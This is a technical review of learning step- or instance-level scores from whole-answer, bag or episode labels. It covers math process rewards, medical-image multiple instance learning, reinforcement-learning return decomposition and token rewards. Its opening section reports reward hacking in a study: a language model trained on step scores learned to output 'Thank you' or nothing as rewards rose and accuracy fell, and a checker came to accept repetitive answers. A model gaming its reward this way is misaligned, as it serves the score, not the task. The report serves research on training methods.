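They trained a scorer on human labels for individual steps and used it to train language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed at update 25 for a seven-billion-parameter model. By update 80, the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30.

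With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 updates. The reported average using step scores alone is 49.3, but the five listed results average 48.3, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. Training on final answers alone also gave 48.3, but took roughly three times as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. Step scores combined with known answers for a tenth of the problems gave 53.3. Nearly all of that gain comes from AMC23, where the score was 82.5 instead of 60. On the other four benchmarks, the three methods average between 45.3 and 46.0. All these scores come from the best saved version of each model.

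The collapse is strong evidence against summing these step scores without adjustment. It is weaker evidence for the minimum in particular, because switching from the sum to the minimum also makes the rewards smaller. A sum can grow with the number of steps, while the minimum stays within the range of a single reward. Comparing the minimum with an average of the rewards would help separate the effect of using the minimum from the effect of smaller rewards.

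Using the minimum step score only delayed the model's exploitation of the scores. When Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone, rewards kept rising after update 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you" or nothing. They attribute this to the scorer, which rates each step without information about whether anything follows. Taking the minimum does not discourage short responses, because further steps can lower it but never raise it. Training on the known answers as well helped prevent this.

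Another run, with known answers and doubled step rewards, collapsed at update 365, after the answer checker had started accepting long, repetitive responses as correct.

### When contributions accumulate

A sum is the right rule when each step contributes separately to the total, as when a game adds up points or an examiner gives one mark for each correct line. Suppose one player collects nine coins worth one point each and then loses a point, while another collects none and loses a point. Their totals are 8 and −1, but the minimum is −1 for both, so a learner trained on the minimum would not be rewarded for collecting the coins. Cheng and colleagues themselves note that frequent rewards support stable training in games and robotics.

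Sums also have an advantage when a solution has several faults. Under the minimum, the second faulty calculation in the example above gets no blame, so the model learns little about that step until it stops making the first mistake.

### When a later step repairs an error

Scoring a solution by its lowest step score assumes that an error can't be undone. Suppose a model makes a slip at step three, corrects it at step four and reaches the right answer. If the steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the minimum is 0.1 and the mean is 0.74. An engineer who picks solutions by their minimum would choose one whose steps all score 0.5 over this one.

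In the training method of Cheng and colleagues, the slip lowers the credit for all three opening steps, and the correction gets no credit. This could discourage checking and backtracking, which they note can improve reasoning.

Repaired slips also mislead a scorer trained on verdicts, because these wrong steps appear in solutions that pass. If models often repair a certain kind of slip, the scorer will learn to treat it as harmless.

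Jia and colleagues leave self-correction out of their main analysis but say that a simple change of definition would cover it. One option is to count a prefix as wrong only if it contains an uncorrected error. Labels can then change from wrong back to right, and the verdict is the label of the last prefix instead of the worst one. But the verdict then places no constraint on the earlier prefixes, which are the ones the engineer wants to score.

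Sabato and Tishby's theory also covers rules that combine minimums and maximums. For example, the score of a solution with two separate attempts could be the higher of their two minimums. If the lowest score were 0.1 in the first attempt and 0.9 in the second, the solution would get 0.9. But the learner must know the rule in advance, including where the second attempt begins, and a model that corrects itself halfway through a calculation may not mark that point.

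## How instance scores fare when checked against instance labels

Researchers can check a model's instance scores directly when some instances have labels, whichever aggregation rule the model uses. Several medical imaging data sets allow this. A computed tomography (CT) scan is a bag of two-dimensional slices, and a digitised tissue slide is a bag of small image patches. In some collections, experts have labelled the slices or patches that show disease as well as the whole scan or slide. Researchers train a model on the bag labels alone, then compare its instance scores with the withheld instance labels.

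They use three main measures:

- AUROC is the chance that a random positive instance scores higher than a random negative one. Random scores get 0.5.
- AUPRC averages the share of true positives among the top-scoring instances as the cut-off falls far enough to include every positive. Random scores get roughly the overall share of positives.
- Calibration error is the typical gap between scores and observed frequencies. If patches with a score of 0.8 show cancer 60% of the time, their gap is 0.2.

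AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the order of the scores, so a model can rank instances perfectly with scores that make no sense as probabilities.

### Attention weights against a fixed bell curve

In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification*, Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues (2026) tested attention weights on 21,744 head CT scans with 20 to 60 slices each. The scan labels showed only whether there was bleeding inside the skull. As a baseline, they ignored the images and gave every scan a bell curve of weights centred on its middle slice.

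The learned methods were the attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues ("plain attention"), a version of it that smooths the descriptions of neighbouring slices, and TransMIL, which updates each slice's description using the other slices before combining them.

| Method | Share of weight on positive slices | Slice AUROC | Slice AUPRC | Scan AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred bell curve | 0.701 | 0.850 | 0.710 | – |
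| Equal weights | 0.359 | 0.500 | 0.359 | 0.920 |
| Plain attention | 0.547 | 0.736 | 0.634 | 0.919 |
| TransMIL | 0.435 | 0.792 | 0.659 | 0.925 |
| Smoothed attention | 0.509 | 0.831 | 0.713 | 0.925 |

The bell curve did best on the first two measures. According to the paper's introduction, no learned method beat it on AUPRC either, but smoothed attention was ahead by less than the variation between runs. The bell curve does well because bleeding tends to appear near the middle of a scan. Without this baseline, an AUROC of 0.831 would look like good evidence that the model had learned to recognise bleeding.

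A model that weighted all slices equally classified whole scans as well as one with plain attention. In scans with bleeding, about a third of the slices show it, so an average over the slices contains a strong signal. Finding the right slices would therefore have done little to help the model predict the scan labels.

Slice scores may be poor even when the data contain enough information for better ones. *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* (Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes, 2026) also tests plain attention on artificial bags, for which the best possible scores can be calculated. Each positive bag contains a run of 12 slightly unusual instances. Plain attention reached an AUROC of 0.751 on bags, where the best possible was 0.810, but only 0.546 on instances, where the best possible was 0.884.

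### Ranking and calibration on tissue slides

*SGPMIL* (Lolos, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models on two collections of slides. CAMELYON16 contains lymph-node slides, some of which show breast cancer that has spread. BRACS contains benign, atypical and malignant breast tissue. The paper rescaled each model's attention scores to between 0 and 1 and treated them as probabilities. The table shows six of the models. CLAM adds a clustering task to attention, while MixMIL, AGP and SGPMIL learn a distribution of plausible attention scores for each patch.

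| Model | CAMELYON16 AUROC | CAMELYON16 calibration error | BRACS AUROC | BRACS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention | 0.910 | 0.191 | 0.560 | 0.062 |
| CLAM | 0.792 | 0.245 | 0.590 | 0.061 |
| TransMIL | 0.803 | 0.110 | 0.852 | 0.188 |
| MixMIL | 0.670 | 0.256 | 0.528 | 0.033 |
| AGP | 0.950 | 0.046 | 0.832 | 0.188 |
| SGPMIL | 0.979 | 0.059 | 0.899 | 0.050 |

Plain attention ranked the CAMELYON16 patches well but had a calibration error of 0.191. On BRACS, MixMIL had the lowest calibration error although it ranked patches little better than chance. A model that uses the overall share of positive patches as the predicted probability for every patch would be perfectly calibrated but useless for locating disease, so calibration is informative only alongside a measure of ranking.

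SGPMIL builds on AGP and drops the requirement that the weights in a bag add up to 1, which lets many patches score highly at once. On CAMELYON16, this change alone raised AGP's calibration error from 0.080 to 0.320 and lowered its patch AUROC from 0.953 to 0.822. When Lolos and colleagues also made the average attention score depend directly on a patch's features, the AUROC rose to 0.970 and the error fell to 0.103. Further changes reduced the error to about 0.05.

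A model that classifies slides accurately can still score patches poorly. In *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026), TransMIL had a slide AUROC of 0.999 on CAMELYON16 but a patch AUPRC of only 0.282, while plain attention had a slide AUROC of 0.987 and a patch AUPRC of 0.932. One likely reason is that TransMIL mixes information between patches, so evidence of a tumour can influence the weight of a patch elsewhere on the slide. *Instance-level accuracy versus bag-level accuracy in multi-instance learning* (Vanwinckelen and colleagues, 2016) had already found that a better score at one level does not imply a better score at the other.

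The ranking of methods also varies between studies. Lolos and colleagues found that CLAM was much worse at locating tumours than plain attention, whereas Chraki and colleagues found it slightly better, with an AUPRC of 0.944. Both studies used the same pathology image encoder, but they differed in magnification, training and measure. A method's published patch score is therefore weak evidence of how another team's version will perform.

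### Shortcuts that the any-positive rule forbids

Many MIL models predict a bag's label from its highest instance score, so adding an instance can never lower the prediction, as the any-positive rule requires. If a model instead averages the instances' feature vectors before classifying the bag, adding an instance can lower the prediction.

Suppose every healthy scan in the training data has a printed mark on one slice. A model could learn to predict bleeding unless it finds the mark, and it would do well on test scans from the same source. But if someone added the mark to a scan with bleeding, the model would wrongly switch its prediction from positive to negative.

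Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, propose "algorithmic unit tests" for violations of this kind. The tests are artificial data sets that a model can solve while following the any-positive rule. A model that breaks the rule is exposed by its failure. All five methods they evaluated failed at least one test. Failing is a fault only if the rule holds for the task. It does not hold in the beach example, so a model there would be right to use evidence against a label.

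### A condition on how models combine instances

Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, look for the cause of poor instance scores in the models' design. They argue that a model can learn to label instances only if the rest of the bag adds no new ways of predicting an instance's label. They write this necessary condition as H_add ⊆ H_inst, where H_inst is the set of prediction rules that use only the instance's own features and H_add is the set of rules that the model gains from anything outside the instance.

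| Design | What the model combines | Learnable for instances, according to Jang and Kwon |
|---|---|---|
| Instance pooling | Separate predictions | Only if the instances in a bag are independent |
| Embedding pooling | Descriptions | No |
| Attention pooling | Weighted descriptions | No |
| Additive pooling | Predictions from weighted descriptions | No |
| Conjunctive pooling | Weighted predictions from unweighted descriptions | Yes |

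Attention and additive pooling fail because the weights depend on the whole bag and the model applies them before it classifies anything. In the earlier example with relevance scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, raising the second score to 2 reduces the first instance's weight from 0.71 to 0.44, so the classifier receives a different input for the first instance even though that instance has not changed. In conjunctive pooling, the classifier receives the original description, and the weight only multiplies its prediction.

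Jang and Kwon use the same point against Javed and colleagues, who claimed that the contributions in an additive model are proportional to Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a total among its contributors. Jang and Kwon say that the proof wrongly treats a weighted description as the instance's own description. They also see support for their theory in Raff and Holt's results. By Jang and Kwon's account, the models in those results learned the positive instances when they pooled separate predictions but not when they pooled descriptions.

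The positive result for conjunctive pooling does not establish that a model learns the hidden instance labels, because the formal definition of the training data pairs each instance with its bag's label instead. A model can predict the bag labels as well as possible and still be wrong about the hidden ones. The theorem is also meant to cover dependent instances, but Sabato and Tishby's counterexample rules out a general guarantee of correct hidden labels for any design.

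A model can fail the condition and still score instances well on a particular data set. Plain attention fails the condition but had a patch AUROC of 0.910 on CAMELYON16. The argument is still useful because it shows that, in several popular designs, an instance's score can change with the other instances in its bag, so accurate bag predictions don't guarantee that the instance's score is accurate.

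### Adding a prior on the attention weights

The success of the bell curve suggests building some knowledge of where positives occur into the training. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes do this with a penalty called Normal Guidance:

1. Calculate the mean and variance of the slice positions, weighted by the model's attention.
2. Draw a bell curve with that mean and variance.
3. Penalise the model for the difference between its weights and the curve.

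The curve moves with the attention, so it need not be centred on the middle slice. But a single curve suits only one region. If a model puts half its weight on slice 10 and half on slice 30, the curve peaks at slice 20, which may contain nothing relevant. A second version gives each part of a transformer's attention its own curve, so the model can cover several regions.

The table shows AUROC for slices in positive scans. The last row gives the score of a model trained on slice labels, which estimates the best achievable result with the same image features.

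| Method | Head | Chest | Abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred bell curve | 0.850 | 0.780 | 0.573 |
| Plain attention | 0.736 | 0.558 | 0.526 |
| Smoothed attention | 0.831 | 0.688 | 0.564 |
| Attention with Normal Guidance | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.663 |
| Trained on slice labels | 0.896 | 0.871 | 0.717 |

These large gains bring chest scans close to the estimated ceiling. Accuracy on whole scans hardly changed, rising from 0.664 to 0.678 for chest scans, so the model was much better at locating a blood clot in a scan known to contain one than at deciding whether a scan contained one. The slice results leave out healthy scans, where the weights still have to add up to 1.

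The prior helps only if it suits the data and the model can already detect some signal. On the artificial bags, where each positive instance is only slightly unusual, Normal Guidance barely changed the instance AUROC of plain attention, leaving it at 0.541.

### Training with counterfactual attention

CAR-MIL, the method of Chraki and colleagues, trains a second set of attention weights alongside the first. Both sets use the same image features and classifier. The loss pushes the second set to stay close to the first while giving less support to the correct label. Instances that lose weight in the second set likely support the prediction, and those that gain weight are evidence against it.

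On artificial bags of handwritten digits, the method identified both kinds of evidence much better than plain attention. In a task where the label depends on whether a bag contains an 8, a 9 or both, the AUPRC averaged over supporting and opposing evidence rose from 0.531 to 0.897, but the AUPRC for supporting evidence alone stayed at 0.868. A simpler technique, which passes each instance separately through a trained plain-attention model, reached 0.877 on the average and 0.879 on supporting evidence. Most of the gain in this task therefore came from having a separate score for opposing evidence.

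On real slides from CAMELYON16, patch AUPRC rose slightly, from 0.932 to 0.948, with one measure of the distance between the two sets of weights, and fell to 0.917 with another.

Chraki and colleagues also removed patches in order of importance and recorded the model's confidence. Confidence fell steadily for CAR-MIL but not for plain attention. This test needs no patch labels, but it shows only whether the scores identify the patches the model relies on. A model that detects forks instead of spoons would pass if it scored the forks highest.

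### Distilling bag predictions into instance labels

*LadderMIL* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses distillation, which trains one classifier on the outputs of another. It first trains on slide labels, then gives their slide's label to the 5% of patches with the highest attention and trains the attention network to predict these labels. When accuracy on slides stops improving, it raises the share of patches labelled this way in steps to as much as 20%.

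On a healthy slide, all these labels are right. On a positive slide with 10,000 patches, of which 200 show a tumour, at least 300 of the first 500 labels are wrong. When 20% of the patches are labelled, at least 1,800 of the 2,000 labels are wrong. The method therefore suits diseases that cover much of a slide better than small tumours.

With features from a general-purpose image network, LadderMIL raised the slide AUROC on CAMELYON16 to 0.865, from 0.758 for the best earlier method tested. This gain is in slide-level prediction, and part of it may come from also giving the model each patch's position. Wu and colleagues also offer a proof that their method can learn instance labels, based on its meeting Jang and Kwon's condition. But that condition is only a necessary one, so meeting it does not prove that the method can learn instance labels. The relevance scores in plain attention, before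 the weights are normalized to sum to 1, also depend only on the instance itself.

*Denoising Mutual Knowledge Distillation in Bi-Directional Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) describes a slide classifier and a patch classifier that learn from each other, and reports improvements at both levels. The method hides patches that the patch classifier already rates as positive, so that the slide classifier learns to use less obvious ones too. If this hides every positive patch, the slide's label is wrong for the patches that remain. To limit the effect of such errors, the method also trains each classifier on its own confident predictions.

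### Where instance scores are accurate

The clearest success is on CAMELYON16, where most of the models Chraki and colleagues tested reached a patch AUPRC above 0.9. Three features of the data probably explain this.

First, predicting the slide label depends on finding particular patches. Equal weights gave a slide AUROC of only 0.625, compared with 0.987 for plain attention, whereas the two were level on head scans. Second, normal tissue also appears on healthy slides, which make up 160 of the 270 training slides, so a model can learn from the slide labels that it is negative. Doran and Ray express this condition through γ. Third, the image features already separate tumour from normal tissue. Plain attention reached 0.987 with features from a network trained on tissue images, but only 0.621 in Wu and colleagues' experiments, which used features from a network trained on everyday photographs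 and also differed in other settings.

On the chest scans, plain attention was close to chance at identifying positive slices. The method that succeeded also used the fact that positive slices tend to be next to one another.

### Checking scores with a small labelled set

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to rely on instance scores learned from bag labels:

1. Label some instances in a random sample of bags, and keep them out of training. With 100 independent positives and 100 independent negatives, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.03. That is enough to detect the gap of 0.114 between plain attention and the bell curve on head scans, but not the gap of 0.019 for smoothed attention. Neighbouring instances resemble one another, so a few labels from each of many bags are worth more than many labels from a few. If the any-positive rule holds, negative bags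 supply further negatives at no cost.
2. Compare the scores with a baseline that ignores the content of the instances. For scans, this could be the position of a slice. For written solutions, it could be the position or length of a step.
3. Report accuracy on bags and on instances separately. For instances, give a measure of ranking and, if anyone will read the scores as probabilities, a measure of calibration. Include instances from negative bags.
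4. Choose any cut-off on one part of the labelled set and test it on another. Lolos and colleagues instead reported each model's patch accuracy at its best cut-off, which makes figures such as SGPMIL's 91% on CAMELYON16 somewhat optimistic.

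## Learning step rewards from episode returns

In a simulated game, a researcher can hide the reward for every step, give the learner only each episode's total, and later compare the learned step rewards with the hidden ones. Few researchers make this comparison. They usually want a good policy, so they judge a method by the trained agent's return, which is weak evidence that the step rewards are right.

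Return decomposition is LLP with a total in place of a proportion, followed by policy training:

1. The agent completes some episodes and records the steps and the return of each.
2. A reward model learns to give each step a reward, so that the rewards in an episode add up to its return.
3. The agent trains on these rewards as if they came from the environment.
4. The new policy produces new episodes, and the cycle repeats.

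An agent could learn directly from the returns, but late rewards slow learning. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method, passes value estimates back from each step to the one before. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that the number of updates this method needs to correct its errors grows exponentially with the delay of the reward.

### Fitting the total

Let r̂(s, a) be the learned reward for taking action a in state s, and let R be the return. The least-squares objective is the average over episodes of

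(R − [r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H)])².

Learning step rewards from episode returns uses the bag-level loss with a sum instead of a mean. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2021) proves regret bounds, or limits on how much return an agent loses while it learns, for agents that estimate rewards by least squares.

Suppose a robot has two types of step, a stride (A) and a stumble (B), and completes three episodes.

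| Episode | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A, B | 3 |
| 2 | A, B, B | 0 |
| 3 | A, A, A | 6 |

If a and b are the learned rewards, the objective is proportional to

(3 − 2a − b)² + (0 − a − 2b)² + (6 − 3a)².

It is zero only when a = 2 and b = −1, so the learned rewards are 2 points for a stride and −1 for a stumble.

Realistic tasks have far more kinds of step than returns, so a neural network can fit every return with many different sets of step rewards. For example, many researchers use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which virtual robots learn to walk, hop or swim in episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

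Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, fit the total with a Transformer, a network in which the reward for a step can depend on everything before it but nothing after it. Excluding later steps matters because policy training credits an action only with rewards from its own step onwards. If the reward for step three depended on the action at step five, that action would get no credit for its effect on that reward.

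They also correct for learned rewards that don't add up to the return. If the return is 10 and the learned rewards add up to 8, training credits the missing 2 to every action in the episode. This makes the policy update right on average even when the step rewards are wrong. On a walking task, the correction made training less sensitive to how well the reward model fitted the returns.

The table gives the trained agents' returns after five million steps. PPO, a standard policy-training method, received only the return here. The cross-entropy method tries many policies and repeatedly narrows its search to the best ones.

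| Task | PPO | Cross-entropy method | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 437 | 97 | 1,462 |
| Walker2d | 266 | 205 | 3,217 |
| Humanoid | 516 | 426 | 2,209 |
| Humanoid-Standup | 44,673 | about 96,000 | 82,579 |
| Swimmer | 6 | 17 | 135 |

Learned step rewards helped PPO on every task, although the cross-entropy method, whose figures come from an earlier paper, did better on Humanoid-Standup. These scores measure policies, so they don't show whether the Transformer gave the right reward to each step.

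### From one step to the whole episode

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, use a simpler method that needs no reward model. They reward a step with the average return of all past episodes that contain it. In the example above, A gets 3 and B gets 1.5 before the method rescales the returns to between 0 and 1. The stumble gets a positive reward because it shares an episode with two strides.

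A robot with continuous movements almost never repeats a step exactly. Gangwani and colleagues therefore give each stored step the return of its own episode and rely on the network that estimates action values to average over similar steps.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) connect this method with least squares in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*. Their reward model scores a random sample of L steps from an episode of H steps. Multiplying the sum of these scores by H/L gives an estimate of the episode's return, and training minimises the squared difference between this estimate and the actual return.

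Let S be the sum of the predicted rewards over all H steps. Over random samples, the estimate averages S, so the loss splits in the same way as the instance-level loss did earlier:

average loss = (R − S)² + variance of the estimate.

If V is the variance of the predicted rewards within the episode, the second term is

H²V × (H − L)/(L(H − 1)).

When L = H, this term is zero and the loss is least squares. When L = 1, the fraction is 1, and dividing the whole loss by H² gives the instance-level loss, with R/H as the label of every step. If all episodes have the same length, this is equivalent to spreading each return evenly over the steps of its episode. Values of L between 1 and H give the interpolating loss of Javanmard and colleagues, with ρ equal to the fraction.

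The table shows the best rewards for the strides and stumbles under each choice of L.

| Steps sampled (L) | Stride (A) | Stumble (B) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.67 | −0.33 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

The first row differs from the averages of 3 and 1.5 because it divides returns by three and counts an episode once for each matching step.

Here the difference between the two rewards shrinks to L/H of its true size. The same happens on average when the steps in an episode are independent. If every episode has the same length, shrinking every difference equally doesn't change which policy is best, so an agent can learn to stride from any row. But if the agent can end the episode early, the rewards in the first row make an extra stumble look better than stopping.

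Ren and colleagues sampled 64 steps from episodes of up to 1,000 steps, which makes ρ about 0.015. If the steps were independent, differences in reward would shrink to 6.4% of their true size. In 30 runs on each MuJoCo task, their method generally learned faster and produced better policies than spreading the return evenly over the steps and three other methods.

They also tried subtracting an estimate of the variance term, which gives an unbiased estimate of the least-squares loss, but the resulting policies were worse on most tasks. Separately, they varied L from 1 to 128, with 256 steps in every update. Larger samples generally worked better, but raising L beyond 64 helped noticeably only on HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early.

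Ren and colleagues infer from the first of these tests that the smoothed rewards approximate the true objective better. That is possible when data are scarce, but they measured only the policies' returns. The result shows that the smoothed rewards were better for training, but those rewards could still be less accurate.

A small experiment by Gangwani and colleagues shows how this can happen. An agent moved through a 50-by-50 grid for 150 steps, then received one score, which was higher the closer it finished to the goal. The learned rewards came to favour sensible moves along the diagonal from start to goal, but stayed imprecise in the two corners away from it. The agent still learned better than one trained on the final score alone, because it didn't need to visit those corners.

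### Rewards as changes in a prediction

RUDDER, by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, uses an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence in order and keeps a running memory. After each step, the LSTM predicts the return of the whole episode. The reward for a step is the change in this prediction.

Suppose a game gives 10 points for opening a chest, which requires a key. The agent opens the chest in 20% of all episodes and in 90% of those where it finds the key. A perfect predictor of the return predicts 2 at the start, 9 when the agent finds the key and 10 when it opens the chest. Rewarding each step by the change in prediction gives 7 for finding the key and 1 for opening the chest, instead of the game's 0 and 10.

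These rewards help training because the agent gets them as soon as its expected return changes. With perfect predictions, the expected sum of later rewards is always zero, so the agent can judge an action by its average immediate reward. As with the potentials described earlier, the best policies stay the same as long as the rewards in each episode still add up to its original return. The step rewards differ from the true ones by design, and they change as the agent gets better at using the key.

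The predictor can also miss the step that mattered. If the final state records everything the agent has collected, it can predict the return from that state alone, without using the actions that led there. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem.

On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than averaging returns and exponentially faster than temporal-difference methods. It also improved PPO's scores on Atari video games, most clearly in games with late rewards. Both results measure policy learning. Ren and colleagues found RUDDER less effective than their own method on the MuJoCo tasks. They point out that predicting a distant return is hard and RUDDER needs fresh episodes from the current policy.

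Diaster, a later method introduced in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023), trains a network to score parts of an episode. It cuts each episode at a random point and fits the scores of the two parts so that they add up to the return. An episode of 1,000 steps has 999 possible cuts, so one return supplies many training examples.

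The method calculates the reward for step five by subtracting the score of the first four steps from the score of the first five. If these scores are 2.0 and 2.6, the reward is 0.6. This number can depend on the whole history, so a second network learns to predict it from the current state and action alone. Training without the second network gave worse policies on all four tasks where Lin and colleagues tested this.

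In five runs on each of seven MuJoCo tasks, Diaster beat RUDDER every time. It learned faster than random sampling and even spreading on most tasks but was slightly behind both on HumanoidStandup. One or five cuts worked best. Policies were poor with no cuts, where the network only predicts the return, and with a cut after every step, where the method reduces to fitting single steps.

On four tasks where the robot should move forward quickly, Lin and colleagues also plotted the learned step rewards against the distance moved, with the true rewards for comparison. The learned rewards rose almost steadily with distance. This is some evidence that the method identified what the return depended on, but the plots don't give the size of the errors.

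### When a reward depends on what came before

Early and colleagues measured both step rewards and policies. They were interested in returns given by people, whose opinion of one moment may depend on earlier ones. A gymnastics judge, for example, scores a movement partly by its place in the routine. Their reward for a step depends on the state, the action and a hidden state h, which summarises the relevant history and changes at each step:

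R = r(s₁, a₁, h₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H, h_H).

The learner has to work out both the rewards and how h changes, using only the returns. Early and colleagues tested this on five tasks:

- In Timer, standing in a treasure zone costs a point per step for the first 50 steps and earns a point per step afterwards.
- In Moving, the treasure zone slides from side to side.
- In Key, the treasure pays only if the agent has already collected a key.
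- In Charger, the treasure pays more if the agent has spent longer in a charging zone.
- In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to stay on its landing pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover.

For the first four tasks, they generated 5,000 episodes of 100 random moves, selected to cover a range of outcomes. The model received only the agent's position and action, so it had to infer the time, the key or the charge from the sequence.

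They compared four models. The simplest scores each step separately and adds the scores. A return predictor runs an LSTM over the episode and predicts the return from its final memory, and the step rewards are the changes in its prediction from one step to the next. A direct model uses the LSTM's memory to produce a reward at every step and is trained to make the rewards sum to the return. The fourth is a direct model with a shortcut that passes the current step straight to the part that computes the reward, so the memory only has to keep track of the past.

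The table compares the return predictor with the direct model without the shortcut. The figures are mean squared errors on test episodes.

| Task | Return error, predictor | Return error, direct | Reward error, predictor | Reward error, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 3.15 | 7.31 | 101.8 | 0.263 |
| Moving | 13.04 | 11.13 | 3.03 | 0.069 |
| Key | 0.360 | 0.488 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Charger | 0.689 | 0.628 | 0.037 | 0.005 |
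| Lunar Lander | 0.416 | 1.223 | 0.0012 | 0.00009 |

The predictor had the lower return error on three of the five tasks but the higher reward error on all of them. On Timer, where every true reward is −1, 0 or 1, its reward error of 101.8 means that it was typically wrong by about 10. The reward error varied greatly between runs, with a standard error of 60.

This probably happened because training compared only the final prediction with the return, which left the earlier predictions, and therefore the differences between them, unconstrained. RUDDER trains its network to predict the return at every step, so these results are not direct evidence against it.

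On Key, the model that scores steps separately had a return error of 7.76, because a single step does not show whether the agent has the key. Its reward error was 0.011, almost the same as the predictor's 0.010, so although the predictor had learned how the key affects the return, its step rewards hardly reflected this. The model with the shortcut had a return error of 0.391 and a reward error of 0.001, and was the most accurate overall on both measures.

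The Lunar Lander figures are optimistic because they cover only the best five of ten runs, which Early and colleagues selected by reward error. An engineer with only returns could not make that selection. Many of the discarded runs had stopped improving at a high return error. Their models also tended to predict more negative rewards, although every true reward in this task is zero or positive, and to offset them with positive rewards that were too large.

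To test policies, Early and colleagues gave agents both the learned rewards and the learned memory. Agents using the shortcut model came closest overall to agents with the true rewards and the true hidden state, and outperformed them on Timer and Lunar Lander. In Lunar Lander, they earned up to about 200 points for hovering, while agents using the other two LSTM models rarely earned any.

An agent trained on learned rewards can therefore outperform one trained on the correct rewards. Some errors in the learned rewards may have guided the agent towards the goal, or the learned memory may have been easier to use than the true hidden state. The experiment changed the rewards and the memory together, so it cannot separate these explanations.

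The shortcut model also worked well with wrong labels. Early and colleagues had to swap at least 30% of the returns between episodes before the model became as inaccurate as separate scoring with correct labels, except in its reward error on Timer. However, all the returns came from formulas, and the researchers note that people find it easier to compare two episodes than to give each a number.

### Scores for segments

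Some systems score parts of an episode. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, treat each scored sequence of steps as a bag, which can be a short segment or the whole episode. They show that once an agent has suitable rewards for single steps, it can treat the task as ordinary reinforcement learning.

Their reward model uses attention in both directions, so the reward for a step can depend on later steps in the same bag. They report that it consistently outperformed existing methods. Later steps can help to interpret an earlier one, but using them removes the safeguard that Liu and colleagues built in, because an action can now affect the reward for an earlier step.

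Scoring shorter segments of an episode limits how far a reward model can misplace a reward. If a 1,000-step episode has a score for every 50 steps, a model that matches all 20 scores can misplace rewards only within a segment. With one score for the whole episode, a model could match it and still assign the last step's reward to the first step.

Segment length also affects agents trained without reward redistribution. Gangwani and colleagues tested a standard training method on two MuJoCo tasks, giving the agent its accumulated reward only every k steps. Performance got progressively worse as k increased.

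The right length may depend on the application. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning with Bagged Decision Times* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phone app that suggests physical activity several times a day and measures once a day how committed the user is to being active. The suggestions affect that measurement jointly. If a second suggestion helps only someone who ignored the first, no fixed reward for each suggestion will add up to the right total.

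*EBaReT* (2025) describes a system that bids automatically for advertising space. Because conversions are sporadic, the system groups steps into bags and divides each bag's total reward among its steps. A step's share is proportional to exp(d/β), where d is the step's score from a separate discriminator network and β controls how uneven the shares are. If a bag of three steps has a total of 6, β is 1 and the scores are 0, 0 and 1.39, the steps receive about 1, 1 and 4. A very large β would spread the total almost evenly, giving each step about 2. The shares always add up to the bag's total, so a correct total doesn't show that the discriminator divided it correctly.

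### Token rewards in language models

Engineers can apply the same methods to a language model's response, treating each token (a word or part of a word) as a step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's preferences gives one score to the complete response.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) proposes dividing this score among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights. These weights are already available, so the method needs little extra computation. But they can't be negative, so no share can have the opposite sign to the total. If a response scores −2, even its best sentence receives a negative share or zero.

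*RED* (2024) follows RUDDER in rewarding each token by the change in the reward model's score when that token is added to the response. A good sentence can then earn a positive reward even in a bad response. The final training signal is a weighted average of these token rewards and the original score.

The method uses an existing reward model without retraining it. If that model has learned only from complete responses, its scores for unfinished ones may be unreliable. Early and colleagues found this weakness in their return predictor. An engineer could check the reward model by comparing its changes in score with human labels for a sample of sentences.

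For an agent that uses tools, the score can also change for reasons outside the model's control. If a search happens to find the answer, the predicted return rises even if the query was poor. Repeating the search step several times from the same point would help separate the quality of the query from luck.

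## Whether outcome labels cost more data than step labels

Checking a final answer is usually cheaper than paying an expert to label every step, but the saving could disappear if outcome labels require far more data. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that an agent can learn from returns with moderately more data, as long as the data cover the policies it might choose. Two works from 2026 argue that the need for extra data is fundamental. Much of the disagreement arises because the theorems concern different labels and different goals.

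### A guarantee for policy values

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie study offline learning, where an agent has a fixed set of episodes and can't collect more. Their method has three steps:

1. Split the episodes into two halves.
2. Fit step rewards to the returns in the first half by least squares, as in return decomposition.
3. Use the fitted model to fill in a reward for every step in the second half, and pass the result to any algorithm that learns from step rewards.

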